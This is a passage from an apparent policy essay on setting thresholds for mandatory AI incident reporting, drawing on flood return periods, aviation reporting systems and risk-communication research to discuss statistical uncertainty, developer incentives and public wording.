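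The tiered rule has better precedents. According to Wei and Heim, national and international systems focus on severe incidents, those that predict greater risks, and those with lessons for a whole industry, while local systems can set lower thresholds. The IAEA generally expects countries to have a national reporting system before they join its international one, so the national systems can filter incidents first.

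Experience with voluntary systems suggests that the lowest tier should be compulsory. The Aviation Safety Reporting System has received more than two million voluntary reports since 1975. NASA, rather than the regulator, runs the system, removes names from the reports and can offer some protection from penalties. The railway regulator copied the model, again with NASA in charge, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined. Wei and Heim doubt that AI developers would report as willingly as airlines, because competition makes developers reluctant to share information. A log that 3% of companies contribute to would be useless for estimating a return level.

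### One developer or the whole industry

The number of reports also depends on whether the rule uses each developer's one-year level or the industry's. Suppose ten similar developers each cause two of the register's 20 incidents a year. Each developer's one-year level is then $1.8 million. If each reports every loss above its own level, the authority receives about ten reports a year, compared with about one if all ten use the industry's level of $7.9 million.

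Ten reports a year may be more useful than one, but setting a separate threshold for each developer is a bad way to get them. Suppose one developer causes 11 incidents a year and the other nine cause one each. If each developer's threshold is the loss it exceeds once a year on average, the first developer's is $5.6 million and the others' is $1 million. A $3 million loss would be reportable for any of the nine but not for the developer with the worst record. That developer would file only one of the ten yearly reports despite causing more than half of the incidents. An authority that wants ten reports a year can instead lower the industry-wide threshold to $1.8 million, the level that all developers together exceed ten times a year.

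The developer with 11 incidents may simply have more users, so the authority could use the same threshold for everyone and separately publish each developer's rate per 100 billion queries.

If an industry-wide level moved with the data, new competitors could also reduce the number of incidents existing developers have to report. Ten more developers with the same record would raise the level from $7.9 million to $11.6 million. A fixed severity avoids this problem too.

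### Who should estimate the level

Developers have the best data, but under the frequency rule, a developer that estimated its own level would benefit from making large losses look common, which would raise the level and reduce its reports. It could include every customer's lost business when valuing past losses but count only refunds when valuing new ones. It could also pick whichever of the four statistical methods compared earlier gave the highest level. If the true shape is 0.5, the lowest of those levels would produce 1.6 reports a year and the highest would produce 0.6.

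Under the severity rule, a developer would instead want large losses to look rare, and might leave incidents out of the log or count millions of trivial automated queries as use. This temptation exists under any reporting duty, and an auditor can look for missing incidents. Under the frequency rule, an auditor would also have to look for exaggerated ones.

Under either rule, a developer can gain by splitting one incident into several smaller ones, so the body that keeps the register should decide which losses to group together.

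Having a regulator estimate the return periods is not ideal either. Wei and Heim note that regulators sometimes avoid asking for incident reports because the reports could make them look bad. A high threshold would appeal to regulators for the same reason. Wei and Heim describe bodies without regulatory powers, such as the National Transportation Safety Board and NASA in its aviation reporting role, as better protected from such pressures and more trusted by the people who report. For AI, a similar body could keep the log and estimate the return periods, while legislators or the regulator choose the severity that triggers a report.

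That body would also need to check how complete the log is. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reach the FAA's reporting systems. Most of those reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. The body could similarly check the AI log against insurance claims and press reports. If insurers knew of ten large losses and the log contained only seven of them, the return periods estimated from it would probably be too long.

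### Recalculating an uncertain estimate

Polatel (2026), an engineer with the US Army Corps of Engineers writing for the American Society of Civil Engineers, says there is no agreed schedule for updating such estimates, even for floods. As with the River Lune, adding one extreme flood to the record can turn a "500-year" event into a 200-year or 300-year one, and the public could reasonably conclude that the original label was wrong.

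Revisions would be much larger for a young AI register. Suppose the true average time between losses above $7.9 million is 12 months. The table shows the range of estimates to expect, using the same large-sample approximation as before.

| Length of record | Logged incidents | 95% range for the estimated return period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 20 | 2.4 months to 5 years |
| 3 years | 60 | 5 months to 2.5 years |
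| 10 years | 200 | 7 to 20 months |

After one year, the authority should not publish "12 months" without a range, and even with a range the figure would mean little. The authority can measure changes in the number of incidents more precisely. If the log records 20 incidents in one year and 40 in the next, the rate has probably risen by a factor of between 1.2 and 3.4. If the losses are as severe as before and detection has not improved, losses above $7.9 million have become more frequent by the same factor. The authority could therefore report that such losses have become more common before it has enough data to estimate how often they occur.

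It makes sense to update the published return period more often than the legal threshold. The authority could publish a new return period every year and after major model releases, but review the threshold's dollar amount only every three years or so, on dates fixed in advance.

The rule should state the dollar amount rather than require reports above "the one-year level". Otherwise, a developer could argue after an incident that a better estimate of that level would have been higher. Wei and Heim describe what happened when US rules were unclear about which documents on safety defects carmakers had to hand over. Carmakers denied that there were defects or that the defects affected safety, and one later recalled cars for the problem it had denied.

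Precise rules can have loopholes too. Some state laws didn't require companies to report breaches of encrypted data, and companies used this exemption even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1%. For AI incidents, the rule would have to specify whose losses count and how to value them.

A developer also won't know the final cost of an incident within the first few days. Wei and Heim suggest a phased reporting duty for severe incidents, with a short report soon after discovery and the results of the investigation later. The short report could be required once the developer reasonably believes that losses *may* exceed the threshold.

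### Missed reports and needless ones

Even with ten years of data, the 95% interval for the one-year level in the invented register would run from about $5.6 million to $10.3 million. If the true level is $7.9 million, a threshold at the bottom of the interval would produce about 0.8 extra reports a year, and one at the top would miss about 0.4. The lower threshold is better if a missed report is at least a little over twice as bad as a needless one.

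A missed report could easily do more harm than a needless one. A needless report takes up some of engineers' and officials' time, but a missed one can leave a fault in place that later causes incidents at other companies. Reporting may also deter carelessness. Wei and Heim cite a finding that mandatory reporting of data breaches to state attorneys general reduced identity theft complaints by 10.1% on average.

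This comparison assumes that one report a year is the right number, which a return level cannot establish. Suppose preparing and studying a report costs the developer and the authority $200,000 in total, and its lessons reduce the chance of another loss of the same size by five percentage points. A report is then worthwhile for any loss above $4 million. The invented register would produce 3.2 such reports a year. If incidents doubled, there would be 6.4, and each would still be worth its cost.

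In this calculation, the right threshold depends on the severity of an incident and the value of learning from it. How often incidents occur only determines how many staff the authority needs. If the authority can't hire enough people, it may have to set the threshold to match its capacity, but that is a reason to raise the threshold temporarily and say so, rather than to let it rise automatically whenever incidents get worse.

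### How people understand "once in ten years"

Publishing a return period can warn the public only if people understand it. Polatel has repeatedly heard Floridians say, after a "1-in-500-year" storm, that they are safe for another 499 years. Some households cancel their flood insurance after a large loss.

Experiments confirm that the wording contributes to this mistake. The American Meteorological Society's *With Floods or Baseball, It's a Game of Percentages* describes two experiments by Margaret Grounds, Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn of the University of Washington. In the first, 243 college students each saw one of three diagrams of flood levels for an invented creek, labelled with return periods, yearly percentages or just the letters A, B and C. The researchers told some students that a flood had reached the 10-year mark, or its equivalent, last year, and others that this had last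 happened ten years ago. The students then marked the likelihood of another such flood on a line without numbers.

Students shown return periods thought a flood was more likely if the last one had been ten years ago, as if another were due. Students shown letters thought it was more likely if there had been one last year. Percentages reduced both effects the most. A second experiment with 803 people recruited online found the same pattern, with a stronger effect for return periods than in the first. People who saw percentages still overestimated the risk, but by less than the others, and the researchers found no significant loss of concern.

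The best wording also depends on how rare the event is. *The Effects of “Time” and “Probability” Formats on Risk Perception and Decision‐Making* (2026) compared phrases such as "a 100-year flood" with phrases such as "a 1% chance each year", for hazards that included typhoons and risky jobs. The wording with years made people less worried at extremely low probabilities but more worried at moderately low ones, and the difference faded as the probability approached 50%. The choice of wording therefore probably matters less for a one-year level, which incidents exceed in 63% of years, than for a fifty-year level.

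Polatel recommends stating the chance over a longer period, by telling homeowners that they have about a 1 in 4 chance of a flood during a 30-year mortgage. Bell and Tobin (2007), in *Efficient and Effective?*, found potential problems with this kind of statement. They surveyed residents of a flood-prone community about four descriptions of the same risk: a 100-year flood, a 1% chance in any year, a 26% chance in 30 years, and a map. Understanding a description was not associated with being persuaded by it, and people preferred concrete references. The study was preliminary, so it doesn't rule out Polatel's wording, but it is a reason to test any wording before adopting it.

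Whether a change in frequency is given as a multiple or a percentage may matter little. *Communicating the Impact of Climate Change on Extreme Weather* (Thomas-Walters, Goldberg and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with 10,813 adults in India, the United Kingdom and the United States. Some read that climate change had made floods or heat waves in 2023 at least "3 times more likely", and others that it had made them at least "200% more likely", which the researchers treated as equivalent. All the messages raised the share of people who believed that climate change had made extreme weather more likely, by 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, and the two forms did not differ overall. An earlier American study by the same lead author had found a slight advantage for percentages. "Twice as often" is shorter than "100% more often" and at least as clear.

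### A wording for AI incidents

None of these experiments tested AI incidents or events that happen about once a year. For events this frequent, unlike hundred-year floods, the yearly percentage rises much more slowly than the rate. When the rate doubles from one incident a year to two, the chance of at least one in a year rises only from 63% to 86%, and when it doubles again, to 98%. Someone who saw only the percentages could miss a fourfold increase. An authority should therefore give the expected number of incidents first and the percentage second.

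Suppose the invented register recorded 20 incidents a year for ten years and then 40 in 2029, when people sent 200 billion queries. An announcement for 2030 could read:

> The agency expects about two AI incidents in 2030 that each cost more than $8 million, across all developers covered by the law. That is twice as many as in a typical year before 2029. The agency assumes that people will send about 200 billion queries in 2030, as they did in 2029. The average could be as low as one or as high as four incidents a year. There is about an 85% chance of at least one such incident in 2030, and several could happen close together.

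The announcement gives a calendar year instead of calling the loss a "six-month event", which would suggest that such losses happen on a schedule. It also states that the figure covers the whole industry and depends on the amount of use. The range allows for errors in the estimated rate and severity, but not for a new model that changes both.

Bell and Tobin's findings suggest that concrete examples would help too. The agency could add that $8 million is roughly what a well-known earlier failure cost.

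Polatel advises officials to say explicitly that a recent flood does not reduce the chance of another. The agency cannot always say the same after an AI incident, because the chance may fall if the developer has repaired the fault, or rise if attackers have learned a method that still works. The agency should say which of these applies, if it knows, and otherwise say that one incident does not by itself make another less likely that year.
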